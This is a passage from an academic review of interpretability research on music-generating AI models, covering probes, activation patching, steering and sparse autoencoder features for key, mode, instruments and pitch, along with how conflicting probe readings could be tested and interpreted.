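Linear probes on the same model decoded the chorale's mode from about layer 4, with a peak of 82.1 per cent at layers 8 and 9. The key, one of 18, stayed hard to decode until about layer 10, and decoding reached 65.5 per cent at layer 15. Mode becomes decodable in roughly the layers where patching starts to work, but this doesn't show that both methods detect the same information.

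The paper gives no majority-class baseline for mode, and the 67 per cent suggested by the cadence prompts is probably too high, because the whole collection is more balanced. Silberschein and colleagues used the split from Allan and Williams's *Harmonising Chorales by Probabilistic Inference*, which has 121 major and 108 minor chorales for training, and 81 and 72 for testing. Always answering "major" would be right for 53 per cent of the pieces in either set. If major and minor chorales have about the same number of bars, the mode probe's lead over the baseline is about 29 points rather than 15.

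Silberschein and colleagues also trained probes on merged keys, with one treating relative keys, such as C major and A minor, as a single class and the other doing the same for parallel keys, such as C major and C minor. Fewer classes make guessing easier, so the last column of the table divides the probe's lead over a uniform guess by the largest possible lead.

| Classes | Number | Uniform guess | Peak accuracy | Share of possible lead |
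|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% | 63% |
| Relative keys merged | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 81% |
| Parallel keys merged | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% | 62% |

The number of classes explains very little of the gap between the two groupings. Unequal numbers of bars per key might explain more, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

The researchers conclude that Aria places relative keys close together and parallel keys further apart, as music theory does. But the notes alone could produce the same pattern. C major and A natural minor share all seven notes, while C major and C natural minor share only four. A probe given only a count of each pitch class would probably confuse relative keys too. Merging parallel keys is also hard for a linear probe, because one weight vector has to cover two rather different sets of notes. The researchers don't compare these results with those from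 an untrained copy of Aria or from pitch counts, so they haven't shown that Aria's training contributed to the pattern.

### Steering towards a key or a mode

To steer the model, Silberschein and colleagues took the difference between two of the probe's weight vectors and scaled it to the length of a typical activation, so α = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth that long. They steered only major chorales, at layers 11 to 15 for key and 5 to 10 for mode.

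| Direction | α | Effect on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81% go to the tonic |
| Towards the relative minor | 0.15 | 32% go to its tonic chord (A minor, if the piece is in C major) |
| Towards the parallel minor | 0.1 | 57% go to its tonic chord (C minor) |
| From major to minor mode | 0.25 | Tonic resolutions fall from 110 to 58, and the rest scatter over many chords |

These numbers come from the chords in Aria's output, not from the probe that supplied the direction. The steered music also stayed fairly close to Bach's chorales. On a measure of distance between collections of music, unsteered continuations were 80 from the original chorales. Steering raised this to 85 for relative minor and 107 for parallel minor. For comparison, Bach's fugues are 196 from the chorales.

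The parallel-minor result is more convincing than the relative-minor result. The C minor chord is foreign to C major, so its appearance in more than half the continuations is a real change of harmony. The A minor chord belongs to C major, and composers often move to it from the dominant to surprise the listener, so a third of the continuations can go there without any change of key. Steering at layer 12 alone moved 76 of 118 test cases to the parallel minor, whereas the relative minor required steering across the full range of layers.

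Silberschein and colleagues think that mode has only a limited role in Aria's harmonic decisions, because pushing the model along the mode direction didn't lead to a specific target. Another explanation is that "minor" doesn't name a chord. From C major, a push towards minor could lead to C minor, A minor or D minor, and the probe learned its direction from chorales in many keys. The resolutions might therefore scatter even if Aria does use mode.

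The scattering could also be a side effect of pushing the activations hard in any direction. The mode vector was the longest of the three, and the paper reports no trials with random vectors of the same length. A random push could easily shift the tonic, but there is no reason to expect it to favour C minor, so this objection is much weaker for the key results. All the percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the largest effect.

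### Which connections predict the final chord?

Yu and Xia (November 2026) studied a similar cadence without training a probe. They gave 963 excerpts from folk tunes in ABC notation to ChatMusician and the smallest MuPT model. Each excerpt moves from the tonic through other chords to the dominant and back to the tonic. The input stopped just before the name of the last chord, and the model had to supply that chord's root.

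For each excerpt, an algorithm started from the final position and repeatedly picked the strongest attention link leading to a position it had already included. The resulting circuit, a small part of the network that drives one behaviour, contained 1.7 per cent of the links between tokens in ChatMusician and 5.3 per cent in MuPT. When Yu and Xia set the circuit's attention weights to zero, 83.2 per cent of ChatMusician's correct predictions and 88.3 per cent of MuPT's became wrong. Removing the same number of random links left the predictions almost unchanged.

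Random links are a poor comparison, though, because most of them are weak. The circuits held about 25 and 30 per cent of the total weight, far more than their share of the links. A fairer control would remove random links of similar strength.

A comparison within the circuit partly makes up for this. Yu and Xia removed equal numbers of links of different types. They measured how much more this reduced the correct root's lead over its nearest rival than removing random links did. In ChatMusician, links inside a single chord symbol had the largest effect (1.36), followed by links from chord symbols to other tokens (0.57) and links between chord symbols (0.56). Links that involved no chord symbol had almost no effect (−0.05).

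The models can therefore rely largely on the written chord names. The key line at the top of the input also contains the answer. So the experiment shows how these models process labelled harmony, but not whether they can infer a key from the notes.

In a smaller test on 98 four-part chorales, removing the circuit's links from bass notes did less damage in MuPT than removing random links, while removing links from the alto did slightly more. This was unexpected because the bass often has the root of the chord, so a musician would look there first. Yu and Xia treat the result as provisional because the sample is small and the chord symbols already name each root. If it holds, a chord probe that relies on the bass could be right about the harmony while using notes that hardly matter for MuPT's prediction.

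### Chord root and quality in audio models

MusicGen and MERT have no written chord names to rely on. *Do music LLMs learn symbolic concepts?* (Ma, Li and Xia, 2024) found that both models represent a chord's root better than its quality, and pitch better than instrument timbre.

A second study of MusicGen, Ma and Xia's *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs* (2024), used single chords and reported that the model has difficulty representing chord quality in a linearly separable form. Zhao and colleagues later got 83 per cent on chord quality with a linear probe on the large MusicGen. The studies used different clips, but even without that difference the results needn't conflict. A linear probe can score 83 per cent on classes that aren't linearly separable, because separability requires that some linear probe classify every example correctly.

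Ma and Xia then added directions for other musical concepts to the residual stream, and the probes for quality improved substantially. Changing one attention head in each layer was enough. (Each attention step consists of several heads, which compute their own weights and averages in parallel.)

The improvement must come from what the later layers do with the altered activations. Adding the same vector to every activation just before the probe could not have helped, because it would change each score by the same amount, *w* · *v*, which the probe's constant could cancel. Suppose a later step computes max(0, *x*), and *x* is −2 for minor chords and −1 for major ones. Both results are 0, so the difference is lost. If we first add 3, the results are 1 and 2, and a linear probe can separate them.

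If the added vector depended on the chord's root, a simpler explanation would be that it gave the probe the root, which makes the chord's quality much easier to work out.

In either case, the improved reading comes from a modified MusicGen. It suggests that information about quality was available somewhere in the network, but not that MusicGen normally uses it to generate chords. A quality probe on the modified network could also contradict one on the original even if both were well trained, because they receive different activations.

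### Probing and steering single heads

The large MusicGen has 48 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,536 heads in all, and each head outputs 64 numbers. In *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) trained a separate linear probe on every head. Key was decodable from only a few of them. The best scored 58.5 on dance tracks, compared with 66.7 on the same tracks for Castellon and colleagues' Jukebox probe, which used 4,800 numbers instead of 64. If one key probe uses a head that encodes key well and another uses almost any other head, they will often disagree, and the conflict will reveal very little about the music.

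In *SMITIN* (2024), the same team, Koo, Wichern and colleagues, used such probes to steer MusicGen. They gave it three seconds of music that lacked drums, bass, guitar or piano and steered it to add the missing instrument. At every fifth step, the system adds each head's probe direction to that head's output, with more weight on heads whose probes are more accurate. It also monitors the 16 best probes and stops steering when their median output passes a threshold.

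The success rate is the share of time steps at which those 16 probes detect the instrument. The table gives averages over the four instruments. The distance is a measure of how far the generated clips are from real recordings, so lower is better.

| Method | Success rate | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.319 |
| Text prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.350 |
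| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.336 |
| Constant steering of 64 heads | 49.9% | 0.420 |

### Judging a steered result with the same probe

A success rate of this kind is partly circular. In the earlier three-number example of a linear probe, adding *a* times the weights to an activation raised the probe's score by 1.16*a*. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so the score would rise even if the later layers ignored the change, and a probe trained on random labels would pass the same test.

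At each step, SMITIN takes its probe readings before it adds anything, which makes the problem less severe. But earlier steps have already altered the activations that MusicGen carries forward, so the probes could respond to traces of the steering as well as to an audible instrument. Instrument probes trained on real recordings may also be less reliable on generated music, which evidently produces different activations. The best single-head probe could distinguish real recordings from MusicGen's output with 96.2 per cent accuracy.

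Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate may be too high and compare it with four outside classifiers. Average rank correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. The correlation with human listeners was 0.78 for drums but only 0.45 for piano. Constant steering raised the success rate for piano from 0 to 85.2 per cent, but some of that increase may not be audible, since the probes agree least with listeners on piano.

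The probes also missed instruments that people heard. The researchers played listeners a sample of continuations from above and below the median success rate. In the upper group, the average score was 0.76 from listeners and 0.80 from the probes. In the lower group, it was 0.39 from listeners and 0.17 from the probes. For bass in the lower group, it was 0.48 from listeners and 0.06 from the probes.

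When Koo and colleagues trained the probes on only 10 pairs of clips instead of the full set, the best probe's accuracy fell from 85.1 to 79.1 per cent, but the success rate rose from 23.3 to 31.0 per cent. They suggest that this was probably because the less confident probes kept the steering switched on for longer. A high success rate can therefore result from more steering rather than from a better direction.

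### Steering the pitch and length of notes

In symbolic music, researchers can measure the effect of steering directly from the notes. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, steered the Multitrack Music Transformer, a model trained on orchestral scores. For pitch, they averaged the activations of 1,280 high-pitched passages and subtracted the average for 1,280 low-pitched ones. They did the same for long and short notes.

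Without a prompt, the model's average pitch was 65.7 on a scale where middle C is 60 and each semitone is 1. Steering with α = 2 raised it to 81.2, and α = −2 lowered it to 36.7. The average duration rose from 7.5 time units to 38.1 with α = 2 and fell to 3.1 with α = −2. These directions clearly affect what the model writes, and measuring the effect didn't require a probe.

Steering against a prompt is harder to interpret. Prokopiou and colleagues gave the model 16 beats of unusually low or high music and steered the continuation the other way. They report that pitch moved in the intended direction in 93.4 per cent of cases. But the low prompts averaged between 33 and 48, far below the model's usual 65.7, so the pitch would probably have risen even without steering. We would need unsteered continuations of the same prompts to tell how much of the change came from steering.

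The best layer for separating a concept was not always the best one for steering. Long and short notes were easiest to separate at layer 2, but steering changed duration most at layers 8 to 11. For pitch, separation and steering both worked best at about layers 10 and 11. If two duration probes from different layers disagree, the more accurate probe may be less useful for predicting what the model will write.

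The directions for pitch and duration also overlapped. Their absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.49 across the network and reached 0.81 at layer 3. High passages in the training music tend to have short notes, so steering towards longer notes can lower the pitch as well. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the part of the duration vector *d* that lies along the pitch vector *p*:

*d*′ = *d* − ((*d* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)) *p*

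At a cosine similarity of 0.81, *d*′ is only 59 per cent as long as *d*, so most of the original vector was shared with pitch. Correcting for this overlap raised the success rate for steering both at once from 85.2 to 88.5 per cent. A direction for counterpoint could overlap with register or note length in the same way, and steering along it might then change the music without changing the texture.

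### Side effects in audio

Side effects are harder to check in audio because a program can't simply count the notes. Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, patched MusicGen between prompts that named different instruments or genres. For example, they took the average output of one component over 100 piano prompts and inserted it while the model was generating guitar music. They then ran the result through an outside classifier with 527 sound categories.

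Replacing the output of feed-forward steps moved the music towards the new instrument or genre, while replacing the output of attention steps mostly moved it away. Every intervention also changed the classifier's output much more than a clean swap of the two labels would have. A patch that turns guitar into piano may therefore also have changed the rhythm, texture or sound quality.

Steering has also worked in diffusion models, with similar difficulties. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre on the transformer inside Stable Audio Open. Adding the probe weights during generation steadily raised the probes' own scores, most strongly at early layers. A check with a separate audio-language model gave weaker support than the probe scores did. It confirmed that negative steering removed concepts, but it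 detected concepts added by positive steering only in some settings. Too much steering also degraded the music.

When Staniszewski and colleagues steered only layers 6 and 7 of ACE-Step, the two they had identified by patching, the output changed as intended, according to outside models that compare sound with text. When they steered only the other 22 layers, control almost disappeared. A researcher who had tried only those 22 could have wrongly concluded that ACE-Step doesn't use tempo.

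### Accurate probes with little effect

Most direct comparisons of a probe's accuracy with the effect of intervening on its direction come from language models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports probes for whether a model will give in and change its answer. In two models, the probes scored 0.632 (significantly better than chance) and 0.710, but removing their directions from the activations had no effect. In a third model, where the probe scored 0.778, removing its direction reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Weak probes may explain some failures of steering, although three models are too few to set an accuracy threshold.

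Even a very accurate probe may rely partly on information that has little influence on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted its probes to the directions in which a change most affects later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while steering improved substantially. Sadeghi and Becker found a mismatch between directions for detecting and directions for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations they tested across layers, and they advise checking how well a probe's direction steers before using it for that purpose.

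The closest example in audio is a speech model for voice acting. *What is written in the activations* (2026), by the research organisation LAION, describes probes that gave clear and repeatable results on this model. Adding the probe directions during generation destroyed the output at every strength the researchers tried. The model may still use the information, since a badly chosen vector can ruin the output for other reasons.

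### Testing two conflicting readings

Suppose one linear probe on Aria labels the constructed passage C major and another labels it A minor. To test them, we could make two versions of the passage, one preceded by G–B–D, the dominant of C major, and the other by E–G♯–B, the dominant of A minor. Each chord should favour its own key. If Aria's continuations don't differ between the two versions, we have no difference to explain by patching.

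If they do differ, patching the whole activation would show which layers matter, but not which probe detects the information that matters. For that, we can swap only the part of the activation that affects one probe. Let *h* be the activation for one version, *h*′ the activation at the same position in the other, and *w* the difference between the probe's weight vectors for C major and A minor. The patched activation is

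*h* + ((*w* · *h*′ − *w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

Its dot product with *w* is exactly *w* · *h*′, so the probe now prefers one key to the other just as strongly as it does in the second version. Nothing perpendicular to *w* has changed. We would do this for each probe in turn and count how often Aria goes on to a C major or an A minor chord. We would also need to try random directions with changes of the same size. The possible results are not equally informative:

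| Swaps that change the continuation | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only the first probe's | Aria's choice depends on something along the first probe's direction. The test found no such effect for the second. |
| Both | Both directions affect the choice. They may carry separate information or overlap. |
| Neither | The test doesn't decide between the probes. |

A negative result is weak evidence because a network can store the same information more than once. Suppose the score for a C major chord depends on max(*k*₁, *k*₂), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two copies of the same evidence. If both are 1 and we set *k*₁ to 0, the score doesn't change, even though the model uses that evidence. We may also have chosen the wrong layer, as the ACE-Step results show, or a direction that misses a nonlinear representation. An MLP probe has no single direction to swap, so when an MLP and a linear probe disagree,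 we would have to patch whole activations or use the MLP's gradient, which differs from passage to passage.

Even after a positive result, the direction may overlap with that of another concept, as the directions for pitch and duration do in the Multitrack Music Transformer. A strong effect on the output also doesn't make a reading musically correct. If Aria continued in A minor after a passage that every musician hears in C major, the A minor probe would be a better guide to Aria's behaviour than the C major probe, but a worse guide to the music.

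For texture, the test would need pairs of passages with the same tune over either a broken-chord accompaniment or a second melody. It would have to measure the notes Aria generates next, for example whether the left hand keeps repeating a chord pattern or starts a line of its own. Aria might continue either texture by copying the left hand's recent rhythm and intervals, without representing anything like "homophony" or "polyphony". Both texture probes could then be accurate even though neither direction affects what Aria generates. No study seems to have patched or steered a music transformer to test this.

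## What does a concept label mean when readings conflict?

Suppose one key probe on Aria outputs C major for the constructed passage, another outputs A minor, and the conflict persists after retraining, control tasks and patching. How to interpret the conflict depends on whether "C major" describes a state of the model, the output of a classifier or the music itself. Researchers have defended most of the ideas behind the four positions below, mainly for language models. Nobody seems to have applied them to conflicting music probes, so the last column is constructed.

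| Position | What "C major" means | If another probe outputs "A minor" |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Aria contains and uses something that stands for C major. | At least one probe is wrong about Aria. |
| Decodability | This kind of probe, trained on these labels, predicts C major. | Both results can stand. |
| Several analyses | C major is one valid analysis, and Aria may encode more than one. | Both can be right. |
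| Mismatched concepts | C major is the nearest human name for a pattern in Aria. | Both are approximations. |

### Who holds each position

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) defends the first position for language models. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman treats these conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary, and cites a similar proposal in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023).

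The first condition is easy to meet. The information that a state *R* carries about a feature *z* is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

where *H* is the average uncertainty in bits. If half of all passages are minor, the uncertainty about mode is 1 bit. A probe that is right 82.1 per cent of the time for either mode, the peak accuracy on Aria, reduces it to 0.68 bits. Aria's activations would therefore carry at least 0.32 bits about mode, and any amount above zero is enough. The other conditions require interventions. Steering moved Aria towards the tonic chord of a chosen key but only scattered its chords when the target was a mode, so key has a stronger claim to be represented.

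A representation also need not be accurate, so a probe can be right about Aria and wrong about the music.

For the second position, Davies and Khakzar point out that ordinary probing measures only which properties a probe can predict, not which ones the model uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that a probe's score depends on the classifier, its data set and the model. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the choice of classifier explicit by fixing a family of probes before measuring anything. A linear probe can then predict A minor and an MLP probe C major, and the two results are compatible even though the labels conflict.

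Only half of the third position has direct support. Silberschein and colleagues call the boundary between relative keys inherently ambiguous, but they don't show that Aria encodes two keys at once. The closest parallel in Davies and Khakzar's survey is an experiment in which one network appeared to run two algorithms for the same task at the same time.

A probe that has to choose between two keys could easily miss that a model encodes both. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 if the model encodes C major and 0 otherwise, and the second entry does the same for A minor. A two-way probe with weights (1, −1) and no constant gives a score of 0, and so a probability of 0.5, whether the model encodes both keys or neither. Two separate yes-or-no probes with scores 4*x* − 2, where *x* is the entry for one key, would each output 0.88 if the model encodes both keys and 0.12 if it encodes neither.

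Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for the fourth position. One of their examples is a neuron in a language model that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Calling it a "sentiment neuron" suggests that it matches the human concept, so they would give the model's version a new name. They also cite a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. But they assume that human and machine concepts differ, and whether that holds for music depends on what researchers find in music models.

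### Finding features without choosing the concepts

A probe can only find the concepts that researchers choose for it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns its own set of features from a model's activations, without labels. It converts an activation *x* into a longer list of feature strengths and then reconstructs *x* from only a few of them:

*h* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*z* = *h* with all but its *k* largest entries set to zero

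*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature. For example, features along the two axes would need strengths of 3 and 4 to reconstruct the activation (3, 4), while a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only a strength of 5. If *k* is 1 and such activations are common, training favours the single feature. Researchers interpret a feature by listening to the clips that activate it most.

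Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on five layers in each of the small and large MusicGen models. The largest autoencoders had 65,536 features for activations of 2,048 numbers, with *k* set to 32 or 100. The researchers kept only features active in 1 to 25 per cent of their validation clips, which left 4,697, all but 170 from the large model. Half came from a single autoencoder at layer 2. The total probably includes duplicates, since three autoencoders at one layer each had a feature for distorted rock.

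Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, rock guitar solos and hardstyle techno. Others had no standard name. One responded to sustained single notes on any instrument, another to oscillating bell-like tones, and a third to electronic piano ballads with rigid timing and compressed dynamics.

A feature that the researchers call "Baroque harpsichord" combines the instrument's plucked sound with contrapuntal texture, and also responds to similar cues in Baroque string writing. A counterpoint probe that relied on this feature might be fairly accurate, but "counterpoint" would describe only part of what the probe detects. A second probe could use the same feature to label the same clips "harpsichord" or "Baroque".

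These examples support the fourth position, but they don't show how common mismatches are, because Singh and colleagues selected and named them by hand and don't count the features without a standard name. The number of usable features at layer 2 of the large MusicGen also ranged from 12 to 2,344 depending on the autoencoder's settings, so an odd combination of sounds could come from the autoencoder rather than from MusicGen. The researchers propose treating the features as hypotheses about musical structure.

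Some of the features do affect what MusicGen generates. In most settings tested, steering with a feature moved the output closer to that feature's own example clips for 15 to 30 per cent of features. Ten listeners then compared an example of the target with three clips, one unsteered, one steered in a random direction and one steered with the feature. They matched the target to the feature-steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. The trials used only the 50 most steerable features, so this result doesn't extend to the rest.

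### One feature, two captions

Even when researchers find a feature, they may disagree about its name. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) reused an autoencoder from Singh and colleagues that was trained on the small MusicGen. They trained a network to predict listeners' ratings from the autoencoder's 4,096 features and measured how closely each feature's contribution to the prediction followed the actual ratings. For 30 features, they extracted the two-second windows where each feature activated most strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash captioned these windows, and a professional music producer described them without seeing the captions.

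| AI caption | Producer's description | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, string | String classical | 0.54 |
| Folk, melancholic | Flute texture | 0.44 |
| Pop, energetic | Clear melody and accompaniment | About 0 |
| Hip-hop, tense | Random percussion, harsh high frequencies | −0.47 |
| Classical, calm | Random high-frequency noise | −0.61 |

"Folk, melancholic" and "flute texture" could both describe a sad folk tune on a flute, since the first names a genre and a mood and the second a type of sound. "Texture" here seems to refer to the sound of the instrument rather than the number of lines and how they relate. The last row is closer to a real conflict, since few people would call random noise calm. The producer's description fits the low ratings better, but the AI could still be right that the noise occurs in classical music. Nearly all the AI's captions consist of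 a genre and a mood, a format with no place to mention noise.

The third row may be the closest anyone has come to finding a feature for accompanied melody in MusicGen. But the evidence is one person's description of a few very short clips, and the AI's caption suggests the feature may just be responding to pop music.

The choice of autoencoder may also explain some of the mismatches. Singh and colleagues kept no features at the corresponding size and layer, because every feature was active in too many or too few of their clips. Such features may have no clear meaning for either captioner to find.

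### A key feature that relative keys share

The most direct evidence about key labels comes from the masked encoder MuQ. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* trained three sparse autoencoders together on versions of the same recordings a semitone apart. The autoencoders were forced to use the same feature numbers for all three versions, so feature 50 in one autoencoder should correspond to the same sound a semitone higher in the next. Following these links revealed rings of 12 features, including one for major chords and one for minor chords.

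A third ring was related to key. In a song in B♭ major, one of its features responded to chords on E♭, the fourth degree of the scale, and other chords did not activate the ring. In minor pieces, the ring tended to follow the relative major, so C major and A minor would share a feature that responds to chords on F. Neither key label describes this feature exactly, and the feature could not settle a conflict between them. The constructed passage contains no F, so the feature would probably not respond to it.

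The researchers found no ring for the tonic, but linear probes could still detect it, though less strongly than the fourth degree. They suggest the probes assembled it from other information, such as chords. To test this, they wrote a rule that scores each key by adding up the activations of its main chords. It identified the exact key of 64.1 per cent of 5,434 songs, close to the 64.9 per cent of a specialised key detector. The rule also takes square roots and maxima, so its success doesn't prove that a linear probe could do the same.

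A label can depend on the method of reading. Suppose that only the features for the C major and A minor chords respond to the constructed passage, each with a normalised value of 1. The rule gives the key of C major a score of 1.1 and A minor a score of 1.0, because it adds a small bonus to a major key for its relative minor chord but has no equivalent bonus for minor keys. If the rule treated major and minor keys alike, the same activations would produce a tie, so the preference for C major comes entirely from the rule.

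A comparison with another masked encoder, MusicFM, supports the second position. MusicFM had no key ring, yet linear probes for the fourth degree worked almost as well on it as on MuQ. On the 5,434 songs, the probes identified the key (treating relative keys as the same) 50.9 per cent of the time for MusicFM and 54.7 per cent for MuQ. The best-matching features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 35.1 per cent for MusicFM and 56.6 per cent for MuQ. Two models can therefore have similar probe accuracies but quite different internal organisation.

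But an autoencoder can miss features, so the lack of a tonic ring doesn't show that MuQ has no representation of the tonic. The researchers also didn't intervene on the activations, so they haven't tested whether MuQ uses the ring they did find. In one C minor song, the features were less selective, with several active across neighbouring chords. The researchers mention confusion with the relative major as one possible cause. This is about the closest published evidence to a music model encoding two keys at once, but the song's dense instrumentation and vocal melody could also explain it.

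### How two pitch probes could read one helix

Two probes can also read different aspects of one structure. Psychologists have long described pitch as a helix, like a spiral staircase. Height along the axis corresponds to how high the note is, and the angle corresponds to its pitch class, so notes an octave apart lie directly above one another. Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for this shape in the activations of Jukebox and MusicGen. They used 36 notes covering three octaves, played on 92 synthesised instruments, and reduced the activations to three dimensions. Then they fitted the curve

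*y*(*p*) = *h*(*p*)*c* + *r*(*p*)(cos *θ*(*p*) *u* + sin *θ*(*p*) *v*)

where *p* counts semitones, *h*, *r* and *θ* are the height, radius and angle, and *c*, *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions.

In a simplified version, the radius is 1, and the helix makes one full turn and rises by 1 for each octave. The positions of three notes, with *u*, *v* and *c* as the axes, are then:

| Note | Semitones above middle C | Position |
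|---|---|---|
| Middle C | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| F♯ above it | 6 | (−1, 0, 0.5) |
| C an octave above | 12 | (1, 0, 1) |

A pitch-height probe with weights (0, 0, 12) outputs 0 for middle C, 6 for the F♯ above it and 12 for the next C, so F♯ is closer to middle C than the upper C is. The part of a pitch-class probe that scores the label C could have weights (1, 0, 0), which would output 1 for both Cs and −1 for F♯. The two probes rank the upper notes' similarity to middle C in opposite orders, but both are correct because they measure perpendicular directions of the same helix. This example illustrates how such probes could work; Yagi and colleagues did not train them.

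For every instrument, the notes fitted a helix better than random points did. The score is the inverse of the average squared distance from the fitted curve. It averaged 2.28 across instruments in Jukebox and 1.16 in MusicGen, compared with 0.37 for random points. Random points are a weak comparison, though, since notes on any smooth curve might score higher than they do. The Hammond organ provides better evidence because its notes scored 9.41 in Jukebox and made a clear turn for each octave.

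The shape also depended on the sound. Pure tones scored only 0.62 in Jukebox, while an electric guitar produced two turns per octave. On that helix, C and F♯ have the same angle, so a pitch-class probe that relied on the angle would confuse them. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix comes from the transformer or from the codes it receives.

The helix resembles a structure that psychologists proposed for human listeners, which is evidence against a general mismatch between human and machine concepts. The fourth position seems more convincing for the mixed harpsichord feature and the key ring than for pitch, so it may hold for only some labels, even within one model.

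### An undecided model or an uncertain probe?

A probe's probability of 0.5 for C major can mean that the model encodes the key ambiguously or that the probe fails to recover the key the model encodes. Silberschein and colleagues attribute their weaker steering results for relative keys to pushing Aria in "a direction the model already finds ambiguous". Their evidence is that a probe confuses these keys, but that could also be a limitation of the probe.

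*DirectProbe* (2021) points out that many classifiers can fit the same labels, so retraining a probe on resampled pieces can reveal some of the probe's own uncertainty. If half of 50 retrained key probes output 0.95 and half output 0.05, the average is 0.5, but each probe gives a confident output that depends on its training pieces. Even if all 50 probes output 0.5, this doesn't show that the key is ambiguous in Aria's representation, because the probes may all miss information that is encoded nonlinearly or at another layer.

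We therefore need a measure of Aria's indecision that doesn't involve a probe. Li and colleagues used the entropy of MusicGen's predictions for the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. (The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits.) This measures uncertainty about the next token, which can differ from uncertainty about key. If Aria continued firmly in C major but gave four notes equal probability, the entropy would be 2 bits. If it were undecided between the keys, with G as the only likely note in C major and G♯ as the only one in A minor, the entropy would be just 1 bit.

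It would be better to let Aria continue the passage many times and classify the results by key. The experiment could reuse the two versions from the patching test, with G–B–D (for C major) or E–G♯–B (for A minor) before the passage, and add one with nothing before it. For each version, we would generate enough continuations for 200 to close a phrase in one of the two keys and record the share in C major. At an even split, this share would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. We would also run each probe at the last token of the passage, before the continuation begins. The results might look like these invented ones:

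| Version | Continuations in C major | Probe 1, probability of C major | Probe 2, probability of C major |
|---|---|---|---|
| After G–B–D | 92% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Nothing before it | 51% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| After E–G♯–B | 9% | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Both probes output about 0.5 for the passage alone. Probe 1's output changes with the key of Aria's continuations in the other two versions, so its 0.52 probably reflects real uncertainty in the model. Probe 2 stays near 0.5 even when Aria's continuations are mostly in one key, so it cannot tell the keys apart. If Aria instead continued in C major 90 per cent of the time when given only the passage, an output of 0.5 from Probe 1 would also be a probe failure. If the continuations were evenly split but a probe output 0.95, that output would indicate more certainty about the key than Aria's behaviour justifies.

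The contexts should vary, because a probe could follow Aria's choices in this small test just by detecting G♯. Scales or short melodies in each key would help rule this out.

Silberschein and colleagues have already done part of this experiment. After their one-note edits, about half of Aria's continuations in major chorales went to the tonic. This overall proportion doesn't show that the continuations of any particular prompt were split, because Aria could have gone to the tonic every time for half of the prompts and never for the rest. The researchers also don't report what their key probe output for the edited prompts.

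An even split wouldn't show whether Aria encodes both keys or neither, since sampling could produce the same continuations in either case. Separate yes-or-no probes for C major and A minor would help, if both work on the clear versions. If both gave high probabilities for the passage alone, we could remove each probe's direction from the activations, one at a time. If Aria encodes both keys, removing the C major direction should leave mostly A minor continuations, and vice versa. If it encodes neither, removing either direction should barely change the split.
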